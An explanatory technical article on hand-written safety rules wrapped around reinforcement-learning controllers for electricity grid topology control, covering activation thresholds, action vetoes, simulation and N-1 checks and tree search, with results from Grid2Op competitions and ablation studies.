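# Hand-written safety rules around learned controllers in critical infrastructure

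## The grid control problem and the experiments behind most of the evidence

A learned controller is a control policy produced by training, usually a neural network that turns measurements into an action. Engineers who want to use one in critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid or a data centre's cooling plant, commonly surround it with a rule layer, a set of hand-written rules that can block, replace or add to the controller's actions. One rule may keep the controller idle while the system is healthy, and another may test an action in a simulator before it is applied to the real equipment.

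Most published measurements of the effects of these rules come from simulated control of electricity transmission grids. Researchers in that field share a simulator, test grids and a series of competitions, so they can switch a single rule on or off and count how often the grid fails.

### Lines, limits and cascades

A transmission grid carries power at high voltage from power stations to the regions that consume it, where lower-voltage distribution grids take over. Its nodes are substations and its edges are lines. Generators and loads attach to the substations. A load is the combined consumption behind one connection point. Operators monitor the grid around the clock from a control centre. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), a white paper that introduces the problem to machine learning researchers, lists three constraints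 that operators must meet: every line must stay within its thermal limit, voltage must stay near its nominal value, and production must equal consumption at every moment. In the experiments discussed here, the simulator handles voltage and balance, and the controller handles the thermal limits.

Lines have thermal limits because current heats a conductor in proportion to the square of the current. The hot metal expands and the line sags towards the ground, where it can flash over. Kelly and colleagues name this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Disconnecting an overloaded line is better than letting it sag that far, but its power then shifts to the remaining lines according to their resistance, and one of them may exceed its own limit and trip in turn. Such a cascade can be quick. In a simulated case in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control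 with Adversarial Training* (2021), losing one critical line affected several others after six time steps, and a blackout followed soon after.

The usual measure of danger is line loading, the flow on a line divided by its thermal limit:

ρ = flow / thermal limit

A line at ρ = 0.95 has five percent of its capacity left, and a line above 1 is overloaded. Most rules use only ρ_max, the highest loading in the grid.

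### Changing the topology

Physics determines how power flows through a grid, so operators cannot send it from a chosen generator to a chosen customer. They can change the available paths by altering the grid's topology, which is the way its lines, generators and loads connect to each other in the substations. They can do this in two ways. Line switching takes a line out of service or puts it back. Bus splitting happens inside a substation, where these elements attach to metal bars called busbars. With all elements on one busbar, the substation behaves as a single electrical node. Moving some of them to a second busbar splits it into two nodes.

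An invented example shows how a split can relieve a line. Two generators, producing 60 and 40 megawatts, sit at one substation, and two lines, A and B, run from there to a town that consumes all 100. On a single busbar the power divides by resistance alone. Suppose A has the lower resistance and carries 70 megawatts against a limit of 65 (a loading of 1.08), while B carries 30 against a limit of 50 (0.60). A will trip if nobody acts. The operator moves the smaller generator and line B to the second busbar. Each generator now feeds only one line, so A carries 60 megawatts (0.92) and B carries 40 (0.80). This relieves A without changing either generator's output or cutting off any customers. The drawback is that if either line trips, its generator is disconnected too.

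Kelly and colleagues rank the operators' remedies by cost. Line switching and bus splitting are the cheapest because they use existing equipment. Changing the output of generators (redispatch) costs more because it overrides the electricity market's outcome, and cutting off customers is the last resort. They argue that operators underuse these topology changes because there are too many options to simulate in the time available, so operators rely on experience.

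*Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues, 2020) counts the options on a small test grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. A substation with six elements can connect them to two interchangeable busbars in 2⁵ = 32 ways. Six of those are not permitted because they leave an element alone on a busbar. If two of the elements are a generator and a load, one more is excluded because it puts just those two on a busbar with no line to the rest of the grid, which leaves 25. All the substations together offer only 112 configurations to choose from at any one step, but these combine into over 23 million topologies. On the 36-substation grid used in later competitions, a controller faces about 65,000 possible actions at each step.

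### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step t the controller receives the state s_t, a snapshot of the grid with its line loadings, production, consumption and topology. It chooses an action a_t and receives a number, the reward r_t. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, written π(a|s): the probability of action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy so as to maximise the expected sum of future rewards,

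E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

The designer chooses the reward. A common one for grids adds up 1 − ρ² over all lines, where ρ is a line's load as a fraction of its limit, and counts an overloaded line as zero. A line at half its limit contributes 0.75 and a line at 95% contributes about 0.10, so the controller earns more reward by spreading power evenly. Most of the studies use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to train the controller. PPO runs the current policy for a while, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how much the policy can change in one update.

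Nobody can run this kind of trial and error on a live grid, so the French transmission operator, Réseau de Transport d'Électricité (RTE), provides an open-source simulator called Grid2Op.

### Grid2Op and the competitions

Grid2Op advances in five-minute steps. At each step it takes the scheduled production and consumption, applies the controller's action and computes the resulting flows. By default, a controller may change at most one substation and switch at most one line per step, and equipment that has just operated must wait before it can operate again. If an action breaks these limits, the simulator replaces it with a do-nothing action, as Grid2Op's *Rules of the Game* explains. These limits are part of the test environment and apply to every controller, unlike a rule layer that engineers add on top.

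In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control*, Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof (2023) list four grid failures, any of which ends an episode early in a "game over": some demand goes unserved, a generator is disconnected, part of the grid becomes an electrical island, or the flow equations no longer have a solution. An overload alone does not end the episode. A line loaded above 150% of its limit disconnects immediately, while a smaller overload gives the controller ten minutes to fix it before the line disconnects.

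RTE and its partners built the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions on this simulator and its predecessor. The survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, traces how the task grew harder:

| Competition | Substations | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Topology actions only, over one month |
| 2020, spring | 36 | Planned maintenance outages |
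| 2020, robustness track | 36 | An opponent that disconnects lines; redispatch |
| 2020, adaptability track | 118 | A rising share of renewable power; redispatch |
| 2021 | 36 | Alarms that call for a human operator |
| 2022, repeated in 2023 | 118 | Less than 3% fossil generation; batteries |

The opponent is a program that imitates unexpected failures. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, proposed the version used in the 2020 robustness track. It follows a fixed rule and disconnects one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. Real operators prepare for such events under the N-1 standard, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any single element. Without an opponent, Grid2Op does not test for this.

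*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition score, which runs from −100 to 100. An immediate blackout scores −100, a controller that never acts scores 0, and keeping the grid running to the end of the scenario scores 80. The last 20 points reward lower operating costs, and no team in the 2020 autumn competition won any of them. The winner, a team from Baidu, averaged 59.26 on the robustness track over 24 week-long scenarios. Marot and colleagues call the scale somewhat harsh around zero, where a few time steps more or less could change a scenario's score by up to 20 points. Small differences in score are therefore weak evidence about reliability.

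### The van der Sar study

A competition ranks complete entries, each with its own training method, action set and rules, so it cannot isolate the effect of one rule. That requires an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and holds the rest fixed. The second half of the survey by van der Sar and colleagues is an ablation study, and the rule-by-rule results in the following sections come largely from it.

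The experiments use the 14-substation grid, which is small enough for many training runs. The learned controller is a PPO network with three layers of 256 units that chooses among 133 substation configurations. The researchers trained each variant five times with different random seeds and averaged the results. They split the scenarios into 80% for training, 10% for testing and 10% for validation. The reported figures come from the validation scenarios, which were not used in training.

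They ran every experiment both with and without an opponent, using settings from Manczak and colleagues. Twice a day, this opponent disconnects one line, chosen at random from five, for exactly four hours, so the grid spends about a third of each day with a line missing. They trained one set of controllers without these attacks and another with them.

Two measures matter most. "Episodes completed" is the share of validation scenarios in which the grid is still running at the end. "Steps survived" is the average share of time steps before failure, which also gives credit for failing late. The baseline results are these, with the first figure in each cell for episodes completed and the second for steps survived:

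| Controller | Without opponent | With opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0% / 20.90% | 0% / 1.92% |
| Greedy agent | 100% / 100% | 0% / 9.03% |
| PPO, trained without opponent | 78.6% / 87.31% | 0% / 4.69% |
| PPO, trained with opponent | 35.4% / 57.89% | 0% / 5.74% |

The greedy agent involves no learning. It simulates every allowed action and takes the one with the lowest predicted maximum loading. This takes about 370 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2 for the PPO controller. The computation time becomes a serious obstacle on larger grids, with hundreds of times as many actions.

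The 78.6% baseline for the experiments without an opponent already includes two hand-written rules. One keeps the PPO controller inactive until some line reaches a loading of 0.95, and the other reconnects lines that have dropped out. The study therefore mostly measures the effect of adjusting or adding rules around a controller that already has some. It does not show how a PPO controller would perform without any rules.

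The opponent results are harder to use. No controller completed an episode, so the variants can be compared only by how many steps they survived, and the differences are small in absolute terms. If an episode lasts 8,064 steps, or 28 days, as in the scenarios Manczak and colleagues used, then 4.69% is a little over 31 hours and the greedy agent's 9.03% is about two and a half days. Manczak and colleagues had reported a milder outcome, in which the return from training under their outages levelled off at about half the return without outages. They used an older version of the 14-substation grid, and van der Sar and colleagues warn that results may differ for that reason. The near-immediate collapse probably reflects this pairing of grid and opponent as much as it reflects learned controllers in general.

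Van der Sar and colleagues used different training settings for the controllers trained with the opponent, so the two PPO rows in the table differ in more than their exposure to attacks. When they retrained one set of controllers with the other's settings, some results changed substantially. With five seeds per variant, a gap of a few percentage points in episodes completed could easily be noise.

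### Why engineers add rules at all

Van der Sar and colleagues compare 22 published solutions for grid control and report that all of them use expert rules of some kind. The first reason is that even a controller that is nearly always right is unacceptable if its errors cause blackouts. As of 2023, even the best competition entries failed in over 30% of test scenarios, according to Manczak and colleagues. Subramanian and colleagues thought autonomous control would not be dependable enough for the foreseeable future, and designed their own controller to make suggestions to a human operator. The competitors seem to have had similar doubts. Marot and colleagues observe that in the autumn 2020 competition, every entry with a learned controller checked the controller's proposals by simulation before choosing one.

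Failures are also rare in the training data, so a controller learns little about them. Subramanian and colleagues found that the grid stayed in operation through 297 of 1,000 week-long scenarios with no control action. In the van der Sar study, the baseline PPO controller encountered an overload in 0.008% of time steps, or about one in 12,500, when it ran without an opponent.

Because failures are rare, one proposed remedy is to put more of them into the simulator during training. This has some support, but on the evidence below it is not a dependable substitute for rules. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* reports that a controller trained against a learned adversary got through all ten evaluation episodes without a blackout when no adversary was present, while every other model had at least one. Ten episodes is a small sample,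 though Omnes and colleagues also saw preventive behaviour in some controllers trained under attack. In the van der Sar baselines, training with the opponent raised steps survived under attack by about one percentage point but cut episodes completed in calm conditions from 78.6% to 35.4%, although some of that loss may come from the different training settings.

The remaining reason is that engineers already know what to do in some situations. A grid is usually more robust with its lines in service, so a line that has dropped out should normally be reconnected as soon as this is allowed. A healthy grid is best left alone. A neural network can learn both rules from reward, but this takes training time and the network may learn them imperfectly, whereas a programmer can write either rule in a few lines. Such rules still rest on assumptions about the grid. Van der Sar and colleagues acknowledge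 that the rule for returning substations to their default configuration rests on the assumption that the grid is most stable in that configuration.

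## How the rule layer decides at each step

A rule layer usually contains several rules, and more than one can apply at once, so the rules need an order of priority. The procedure below runs once per time step and combines the rules most common in published grid controllers.

```
 1. Read the loading of every line. Call the highest ρ_max.
 2. Start with the action "do nothing".
 3. If a line is out of service and its waiting time is over,
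    add its reconnection to the action.
 4. If ρ_max is above the activation threshold:
 5.    get the learned controller's preferred substation changes;
 6.    discard any that break the grid's operating limits;
 7.    simulate the rest, and also simulate making no change;
 8.    add the best change if it beats making no change.
 9. Otherwise, if ρ_max is below the revert threshold and a
    substation is away from its reference configuration:
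10.    simulate its return, and add it if the grid stays safe.
11. Send the action to the grid.
```

Suppose the activation threshold is 0.95 and the revert threshold is 0.80. If the busiest line is at 0.97, the learned controller runs. At 0.88, the rule layer reconnects any available line and makes no other changes. At 0.72, it may also undo an earlier bus split.

Published controllers order these rules differently. In the l2rpn-baselines package, a collection of example controllers for the competitions, reconnection always comes first. RTE's *Source code for l2rpn_baselines.utils.gymenv_custom* shows that when a line is ready, the program reconnects it and does not call the learned controller in that step, however high the loading is. It reconnects one line at a time, so two waiting lines take ten minutes. Grid2Op disconnects a moderately overloaded line after about that long. Reconnection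 may relieve the overload, but if it does not, the learned controller may act too late.

In Van der Sar and colleagues' experiments, the program first chooses an action, then makes a reconnection or returns to the reference topology only if a simulation predicts an improvement on that action. The winning entry of the 2021 competition first tries one topology change, then several in a row, then redispatch, and finally considers disconnecting lines if the grid is about to fail. A 2024 design for controlling one zone of a grid reverses the usual roles. Hand-written rules make the topology changes and decide whether an emergency requires the learned controller, which handles batteries and cuts in renewable generation.

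A line reconnection and a bus split can happen in the same step, because Grid2Op counts line switches and substation changes separately. The learned controller and the reversion rule can conflict, because both make substation changes. Designers prevent this with loading thresholds. In all nine published controllers for which van der Sar and colleagues list a revert threshold, it is no higher than the activation threshold, so the same loading cannot trigger both.

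### Four powers of a rule layer

The rules in the procedure affect the learned controller in four ways, and each can go wrong differently.

| Power | Example | Risk if the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding control | The learned controller stays inactive below the activation threshold | A necessary action comes too late |
| Vetoing an action | An action that breaks a limit becomes "do nothing" | An existing overload continues |
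| Replacing an action | The rule layer executes the controller's second choice | The substitute is worse than the original |
| Adding an action | The rule layer reconnects a line | The addition overloads a healthy grid |

Withholding control takes the least computation, since it needs one measurement and one comparison. Replacing an action requires a source of alternatives. The team that finished third in spring 2020 trained two controllers and used the second when simulation found no good action from the first. RTE's code also lets engineers edit an action just before execution, for example to reduce a battery command large enough to cause a failure.

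Adding an action carries its own risk because the rule layer changes the grid without any proposal from the learned controller. One published controller, for instance, disconnects a line after a sustained overload to protect it from permanent damage, but the line's power then moves to the other lines.

### Illegal actions and the risk of doing nothing

Grid2Op's limits on actions are an example of a veto. In one example from the Grid2Op documentation, a controller must wait three steps before rearranging the same substation again. When it rearranges substation 1 and tries to do so again in the next step, the simulator marks the second action as illegal, records the reason and advances the grid without it. The controller can still change substation 8 during the wait, and can change substation 1 again afterward.

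The documentation distinguishes illegal actions from ambiguous ones. An ambiguous action contradicts itself, for example by disconnecting a line and assigning it to a busbar at the same time. Whether an action is illegal depends on the circumstances, so a command that is illegal at one step may be legal a few steps later.

An action that looks legal can also be rejected because of a side effect. In another of the documentation's examples, a change at substation 1 disconnects line 4, whose other end is at substation 4. The controller then rearranges substation 4, assigning every element there to a busbar, including the end of line 4. That assignment would reconnect the line during its waiting time, so the simulator rejects the whole action, including the parts that were allowed. Grid2Op provides a function that removes the disconnected line from the command, so a rule layer that uses it can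 still carry out the rest of the action.

Doing nothing can be unsafe because the grid keeps changing while the controller waits. *AI-Based Autonomous Line Flow Control via Topology Adjustment for Maximizing Time-Series ATCs* (Lan, Duan and colleagues, 2019) reports that 91 of 200 day-long scenarios on the 14-substation grid ended in failure without any control actions. The danger is greater after a veto, because the activation threshold lets the learned controller act only when the grid is already under stress, and a veto leaves that stress unrelieved. If a line is at 1.10 and the controller has two steps to relieve it, an illegal action wastes the first step, and proposing the same action again wastes the second.

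Designers can make this less likely during training. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard grid-control tasks developed with grid operators, includes the remaining waiting times in the controller's measurements, so the controller can learn which equipment is unavailable. Some competition teams penalized illegal actions in the reward. The second-placed entry in the 2020 robustness track subtracted 10 for an illegal action and 300 for a grid failure.

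### What the learned controller experiences between decisions

Rules that handle most time steps also change the training problem. RTE's code handles this with a wrapper, a program that sits between Grid2Op and the learned controller. The wrapper applies the controller's action, then keeps advancing the grid under the hand-written rules. It returns an observation only when the rules supply no action and the controller must decide, or when the episode ends. The controller may act at 08:00 and receive its next observation from 17:35, with no record of the hours between.

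Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a fixed time between decisions. Here the interval varies, which makes the problem a semi-Markov decision process. If τ grid steps pass before the controller's next decision, the value of an action is

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1) + γ^τ V(s′) ],

where s′ is the state at the next decision and V(s′) is the expected discounted reward from then on. The exponent matters. With γ = 0.99, a quiet day of 288 steps multiplies later rewards by about 0.055. A training program that counts the whole day as one step multiplies them by 0.99, and so gives the next emergency almost full weight. RTE's wrapper does not return τ, so an unmodified training program would do the latter. Van der Sar and colleagues adapted their PPO program to the semi-Markov case.

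The designer must also choose how to reward the controller for the steps it missed. The wrapper can return the reward from the controller's own step, the reward from the last step before its next decision, the largest reward in the interval, or the sum. The version with an idle rule uses the controller's own step by default. Two bus splits that perform alike for the first five minutes then earn the same immediate reward, even if one keeps the grid calm for a day and the other for only ten minutes. Using the sum favours the split that lasts longer.

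The wrapper also selects the training data. If the rules alone handle a scenario from start to finish, whether it ends in success or failure, the wrapper starts another one and the controller learns nothing from it. This saves effort on easy scenarios, but it also means the controller never learns from failures that occur without first crossing the activation threshold.

Marchesini and colleagues put idle and recovery rules into the training loop and found that every learning algorithm they tested performed far better and needed less experience. The rules may not save computing time, because the simulator still has to run through the quiet periods. Training the van der Sar baseline took 350 to 460 minutes without an opponent and 87 to 124 minutes with one. Frequent attacks shorten both the quiet periods and the episodes, which probably explains much of the difference.

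According to comments in RTE's code, the rules used in training and in operation should match for the best performance. The activation threshold is the only rule for which the effects of a mismatch have been measured in detail.

### The activation threshold

The winning program in the 2019 competition, by Lan and colleagues, used a rule they called an early warning. At every step, the program simulates taking no action and raises a flag if any line's loading would exceed a threshold λ. If it raises a flag, it simulates the controller's highest-ranked actions and executes the best one. Otherwise, the controller stays inactive. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), a paper on a tree-search controller, credits the rule to Lan and colleagues and reports that all later competition solutions used such a threshold.

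Lan and colleagues tested six values of λ on 200 day-long scenarios. Without the early warning, the controller failed in 7 scenarios. With it, the controller had no failures at four of the values, one at 0.875 and two at 0.975. These differences are too small to rank the values by reliability. The drop from 7 failures cannot be attributed to the threshold alone, because the early warning also adds the simulation of several actions. The average score, which rewards spare line capacity, was highest at 0.925, about 6% above its level at 0.85. They submitted a controller with λ = 0.885 to the competition.

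Later designers have not agreed on a threshold. Van der Sar and colleagues found values from 0.6 to 1.0, with a mean of 0.93. The mean rises with grid size, from 0.90 for 14 substations to 0.96 for 118. RTE's wrapper uses 0.9 by default, with a warning that this is sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

These numbers are not fully comparable because many controllers check the present loading, while others, including the winner of the 2020 robustness and adaptability tracks, check the loading predicted for the next step if nobody acts. With a threshold of 1.0, a controller that checks present loading waits until a line is overloaded, but one that checks predicted loading has one chance to prevent the overload.

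The choice of threshold is a tradeoff between needless switching and late action. A low threshold gives the controller time for remedies that take several steps. One 2024 controller uses a lowered threshold of 0.85 for this reason, because it steers the grid towards known robust topologies and reaching one often takes more than one substation change. But a low threshold also leads to more switching, and Marchesini and colleagues note that experts still debate how often equipment can switch without wearing out. Each extra action is also another chance for a mistake. Lan and colleagues warn that a single bad topology change can do harm long afterwards, since later decisions have to start from it.

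Lowering the threshold during training gives the network more decisions to learn from in each simulated day, but the network must then also learn when to leave a healthy grid alone. The second-placed team in the 2020 robustness track used a threshold of 0.9 for reinforcement learning and 0.999 for the finished controller.

Van der Sar and colleagues varied both thresholds on the 14-substation grid. The table gives the share of episodes completed by controllers trained and run without an opponent.

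| Threshold in use | Trained at 0.80 | Trained at 0.90 | Trained at 0.95 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13.0% | 10.8% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.90 | 56.8% | 46.6% | 42.4% | 32.0% |
| 0.95 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 78.6% | 73.8% |
| 0.99 | 60.6% | 75.6% | 91.6% | 92.6% |

When networks are trained and used with the same threshold, they complete 13.0% of episodes at 0.80, 78.6% at 0.95 and 92.6% at 0.99. Most of this increase comes from the threshold in use. Without retraining, the networks trained at 0.80 completed 64.6% of episodes when the rule layer let them act only from 0.95 upwards. For networks trained at 0.95, raising the threshold in use from 0.95 to 0.99 lifted completion from 78.6% to 91.6%. The remaining one-point gap to the networks trained at 0.99 could easily be noise.

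Lowering the threshold after training is dangerous. Networks trained at 0.95 survived only 19.05% of time steps when run at 0.80, slightly less than the 20.90% for a grid with no controller. They had never trained on decisions at such low loadings.

Controllers that waited longer before acting also spent less time in overload. Lines were overloaded in 0.149% of steps with a threshold of 0.80 in training and use, compared with 0.009% at 0.99. The average number of different substation configurations that the controllers used fell from about 77 to 14, which supports the explanation that the low threshold does harm by causing unnecessary switching. In an additional experiment, the researchers trained the networks at 0.80 for longer so that all variants had equal training time, but those networks still did not catch up.

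The results still do not establish 0.99 as the best value, because the experiment tested no higher threshold. It showed the harm from acting too early but did not reach the point where acting late becomes worse, which Van der Sar and colleagues expect to lie above 1.0. The higher threshold also no longer helped once other changes had improved the controller. When they combined their best settings for the rules, measurements, reward and training schedule, the controller completed 94.0% of episodes with a threshold of 0.99 and 96.3% with 0.95.

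The gain is smaller in absolute terms with an opponent. Controllers trained under attack survived an average of 1.70% of steps at 0.80, 5.74% at 0.95 and 7.04% at 0.99, or about 11, 39 and 47 hours of a 28-day episode. The combined controller for this setting also did slightly better at 0.99 (8.65%) than at 0.95 (7.67%).

Earlier action was not most helpful when lines could fail without warning, probably because line loading is a poor measure of vulnerability to an outage. If two identical parallel lines are each loaded at 0.70 and one fails, the other must carry the power of both, and its loading jumps to 1.40. None of the thresholds in the experiment would have activated the controller before the failure.

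## Simulating an action before executing it

In a simulation check, the rule layer calculates what the learned controller's action would do to the grid, then accepts it, rejects it or picks another. This tests whether the action is good, whereas an activation threshold only limits when the controller can act.

### What the simulator calculates

The simulator needs the present state of the grid, a forecast and a candidate action. The present state includes the topology, the lines in service and the generators' settings. The forecast gives the power that each generator will feed in and each load will draw at the next time step. The simulator applies the action to a copy of the grid and calculates the power flow, which is the set of voltages and currents at which power balances at every node.

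For the net active power P_i that enters the grid at node i, the balance is

P_i = V_i Σ_j V_j (G_ij cos θ_ij + B_ij sin θ_ij),

where V is the voltage magnitude, θ_ij is the difference in voltage angle between nodes i and j, and G_ij and B_ij describe the electrical properties of the connections. A matching set of equations covers reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. A bus split changes which nodes the lines connect, and so changes G and B. The equations are nonlinear, so the program solves them by successive approximation.

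The solution gives the current on every line, and dividing each current by the line's thermal limit gives that line's predicted loading. If the equations have no solution, or if the action would cut off a load or generator, the simulator reports a grid failure.

### The acceptance rule

Write ρ̂_max(a) for the highest line loading that the simulator predicts at the next step after action a, and a₀ for doing nothing. The basic rule accepts a when

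ρ̂_max(a) < ρ̂_max(a₀)

and otherwise does nothing. An action with a predicted grid failure counts as having infinite loading.

The rule compares the action with the predicted result of doing nothing because production and consumption change in the meantime. If the busiest line is at 0.97 and rising demand would take it to 1.04, an action that limits it to 1.00 looks harmful compared with the present value but is better than doing nothing.

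An absolute limit, such as ρ̂_max(a) ≤ 1, is stricter but can block helpful actions in an emergency. If ρ̂_max would be 1.30 with no action and 1.10 with the best available action, the limit rejects that action and the larger overload remains.

Some controllers use simulation to help decide when to act, but not to test the action itself. *PowRL* (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022) describes a program that simulates doing nothing and calls the learned controller if the predicted loading exceeds a safety threshold. The controller's action then goes to the grid, along with any available line reconnection.

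### Vetoing one action or ranking several

The checks differ in how many actions they simulate and how far ahead they look. An invented example shows how much this can matter. A controller ranks three bus splits, with A as its first choice, and the simulator predicts these loadings:

| Option | Predicted maximum loading | After the worst line loss |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.02 | not calculated |
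| A | 1.06 | not calculated |
| B | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.91 | 1.20 |

The check that needs the least computation is a veto, which simulates only doing nothing and the controller's first choice. It rejects A, because A's result of 1.06 is worse than the 1.02 from doing nothing, and the program takes no action. This keeps the controller from making the overload worse, but the line is still overloaded and the program never simulates B or C.

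A ranking check simulates the controller's N highest-ranked actions as well as doing nothing, and takes the option with the lowest predicted loading:

a* = argmin ρ̂_max(a), for a in {a₀, a₁, …, a_N}.

With N = 3, the program picks C. If N is large enough to include every allowed action, the learned controller's ranking no longer matters and the program is a greedy agent.

Simulating only a short list of actions can capture most of the benefit. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that imitates a greedy agent with 208 possible actions. The network's first choice matches the greedy agent's in only about 37% of cases, but the greedy agent's choice is among the network's top 20 in 92%. Simulating those 20 would therefore usually find the same action with about a tenth of the calculations. These figures measure agreement with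 the greedy agent, which can be wrong.

The program can save more time by stopping early. In the study by Lehna and colleagues, the trained controller sorts its actions by probability and checks them one at a time until it finds a suitable one. In the example, this program would reject A and, if an improvement on doing nothing is enough, stop at B. It would never check C, so the result depends on the order of the list as well as on the simulator.

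Designers can also include the ranking check in training. In the Baidu entry that won both the robustness and adaptability tracks in 2020, the network proposes a set of actions and the program takes the one with the lowest simulated line loading. Because ordinary gradient-based training does not suit this selection step, the team used an evolutionary method, which tries randomly altered versions of the network and favours those that perform better. This trains the network to propose a good set of actions, even if its first choice is sometimes poor.

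The ranking may also include remedies from outside the learned controller. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) combines a learned topology controller with a separate optimiser for redispatch. The program simulates both remedies and chooses the one that lowers the maximum loading more. If neither relieves the congestion, it tries the controller's five best topology actions, each with its own redispatch.

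Ranking actions by loading alone ignores their cost, so Fuxjäger and colleagues add a preference parameter that runs from 0 (redispatch only) to 1 (topology changes only). On about 245 simulated days with congestion, a setting of 0.5 used about a fifth as much redispatch as the redispatch-only setting. It left 0.39% of the congestion that occurred without any action, compared with 0.68% for redispatch alone and 5.20% for topology changes alone.

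### The N-1 check

Option C has the lowest loading while every line is in service, but losing one line could push another to 1.20. An N-1 check looks for this kind of weakness. The procedure of Lehna and colleagues is:

```
1. Take a candidate topology action.
2. Choose a line. In the simulator, apply the action and
   disconnect that line at the same time.
3. Record the highest predicted loading in the whole grid.
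4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each line on a chosen list.
   The highest value recorded is the action's worst case.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for every candidate action.
6. Choose the action with the lowest worst case.
```

As a formula, with S as the list of lines and ρ̂_max(a, l) as the predicted maximum loading after action a and the loss of line l,

a* = argmin_a max_{l in S} ρ̂_max(a, l).

In the example, the check picks B. Its loading is 0.02 higher than C's in the intact grid, but 0.21 lower after the worst line loss. Doing nothing and option A are ruled out because they overload the grid even with every line in service.

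The number of simulations in a full search is the number of actions multiplied by the number of lines. The 36-substation grid in this study has 66,918 topology actions, and its opponent attacks ten lines, so a full search over those lines would take almost 670,000 simulations for one decision. More than 97.9% of the actions belong to one substation, for which Chauhan and colleagues count 65,505 valid configurations. The number is so high because the substation has 17 elements, and each additional element roughly doubles the number of configurations.

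Lehna and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using the N-1 search to build a list of 300 actions in advance. Their rule-based controller tries these first, then tries 208 others if none is adequate. The winner of the 2023 competition also used an N-1 search to help build its action list, according to van der Sar and colleagues.

A precomputed list of actions gives weaker protection than a fresh check. An action gets onto the list because it limited the damage from a line loss in the situations tested in the search, but demand and topology may be quite different when the controller uses it. Only new simulations can show whether the grid would survive a line loss in its present state.

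Experiments that filter actions for robustness before training also give mixed results. On the 14-substation grid, van der Sar and colleagues reduced the PPO controller's choices from 133 configurations to the 73 that passed an N-1 filter. Without an opponent, the share of episodes completed fell from 78.6% to 53.6%. For controllers trained and run with an opponent, the share of steps survived rose from 5.74% to 6.66%. The smaller set did better under other training settings, so part of the loss may come from poor tuning. *Learning to Run Power Networks* also found that an N-1 filter was not the best choice for tree search, and suggests that the filter removes unusual configurations needed during severe congestion.

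A fresh check takes less computation if it covers only the best few candidate actions. Fuxjäger and colleagues use this approach in an assistant for human operators. A search first produces a ranked list of actions, and the program adds an N-1 analysis of the states they lead to. The operator can test each action in a power flow simulation before choosing one. The assistant produces its recommendations in under three seconds, whereas operators have from a few minutes to several hours to deal with congestion.

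### Looking several decisions ahead

The checks described so far predict only the next time step, while tree search simulates sequences of actions. It starts from the present state, tries an action, advances the simulated grid to the next decision, tries another action there, and so on. Each state is a node in a tree and each action is a branch.

Trying every sequence is impossible. With 203 actions, there are over 41,000 sequences of two decisions and over 8 million of three. Monte Carlo tree search spends its simulations on the more promising branches. At each node s it follows the action with the highest value of

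Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average reward from earlier trials of the action, P is the probability the neural network assigns to it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The constant c sets the amount of exploration. The second term is large for actions with a high probability but few trials.

Suppose demand in the invented example keeps rising, and both B and C lead to an overload an hour later that no further action can relieve. Option A is the first half of a change at two substations. The second half, five minutes later, brings the loading down to 0.85 for the rest of the day. Grid2Op's ten-minute limit for moderate overloads leaves enough time for both halves, so tree search picks A, which the veto rejected.

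### The 2026 tree-search study

A controller using tree search won the 2022 competition, but designers had little published evidence on which parts of the method mattered. *Learning to Run Power Networks*, by Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (August 2026), varies those parts one at a time. Its controller is modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by combining tree search with a neural network.

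The researchers used the 14-substation grid and 1,004 scenarios of 8,064 steps. The search begins when a line's loading exceeds 0.98, and each later node is another state above that threshold. If the simulated grid runs for 200 steps without reaching such a state, the search counts the action as a recovery. It stops after 50 recoveries or 250 simulations, then picks the action whose branch kept the grid running longest. These choices also serve as training examples for the network. Hand-written rules reconnect lines and return the grid to its reference topology when loading is low.

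| Controller | Average peak, steps survived | Share of episode |
|---|---|---|
| Best PPO controller | 7,403 | 91.80% |
| Tree search, original reward | 7,486 | 92.83% |
| Tree search, survival reward | 7,937 | 98.43% |

The original reward falls as line loading rises and as more lines go out of service. The survival reward is 1 for each step in which the grid keeps running and 0 for a grid failure or an illegal action. Tree search's advantage over PPO rose from about one point to 6.6 points after the researchers switched to the survival reward. The switch seems to help tree search in particular, since van der Sar and colleagues found that a constant survival reward made almost no difference to PPO.

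Another experiment tested how much the search needs learned guidance. A version that used neither the network's probabilities nor an estimate of future value reached an average peak of 7,220 steps. The version with learned probabilities and a hand-written value estimate reached 7,250, but needed far more training to perform well. A version that learned the value estimate was so slow that it completed only 20 to 30 million training steps in 72 hours. On this grid, the simulator seems to contribute more to the search than the network does. The researchers did not test unguided search with the settings of the 98.43% controller, so whether it can match that controller is unknown.

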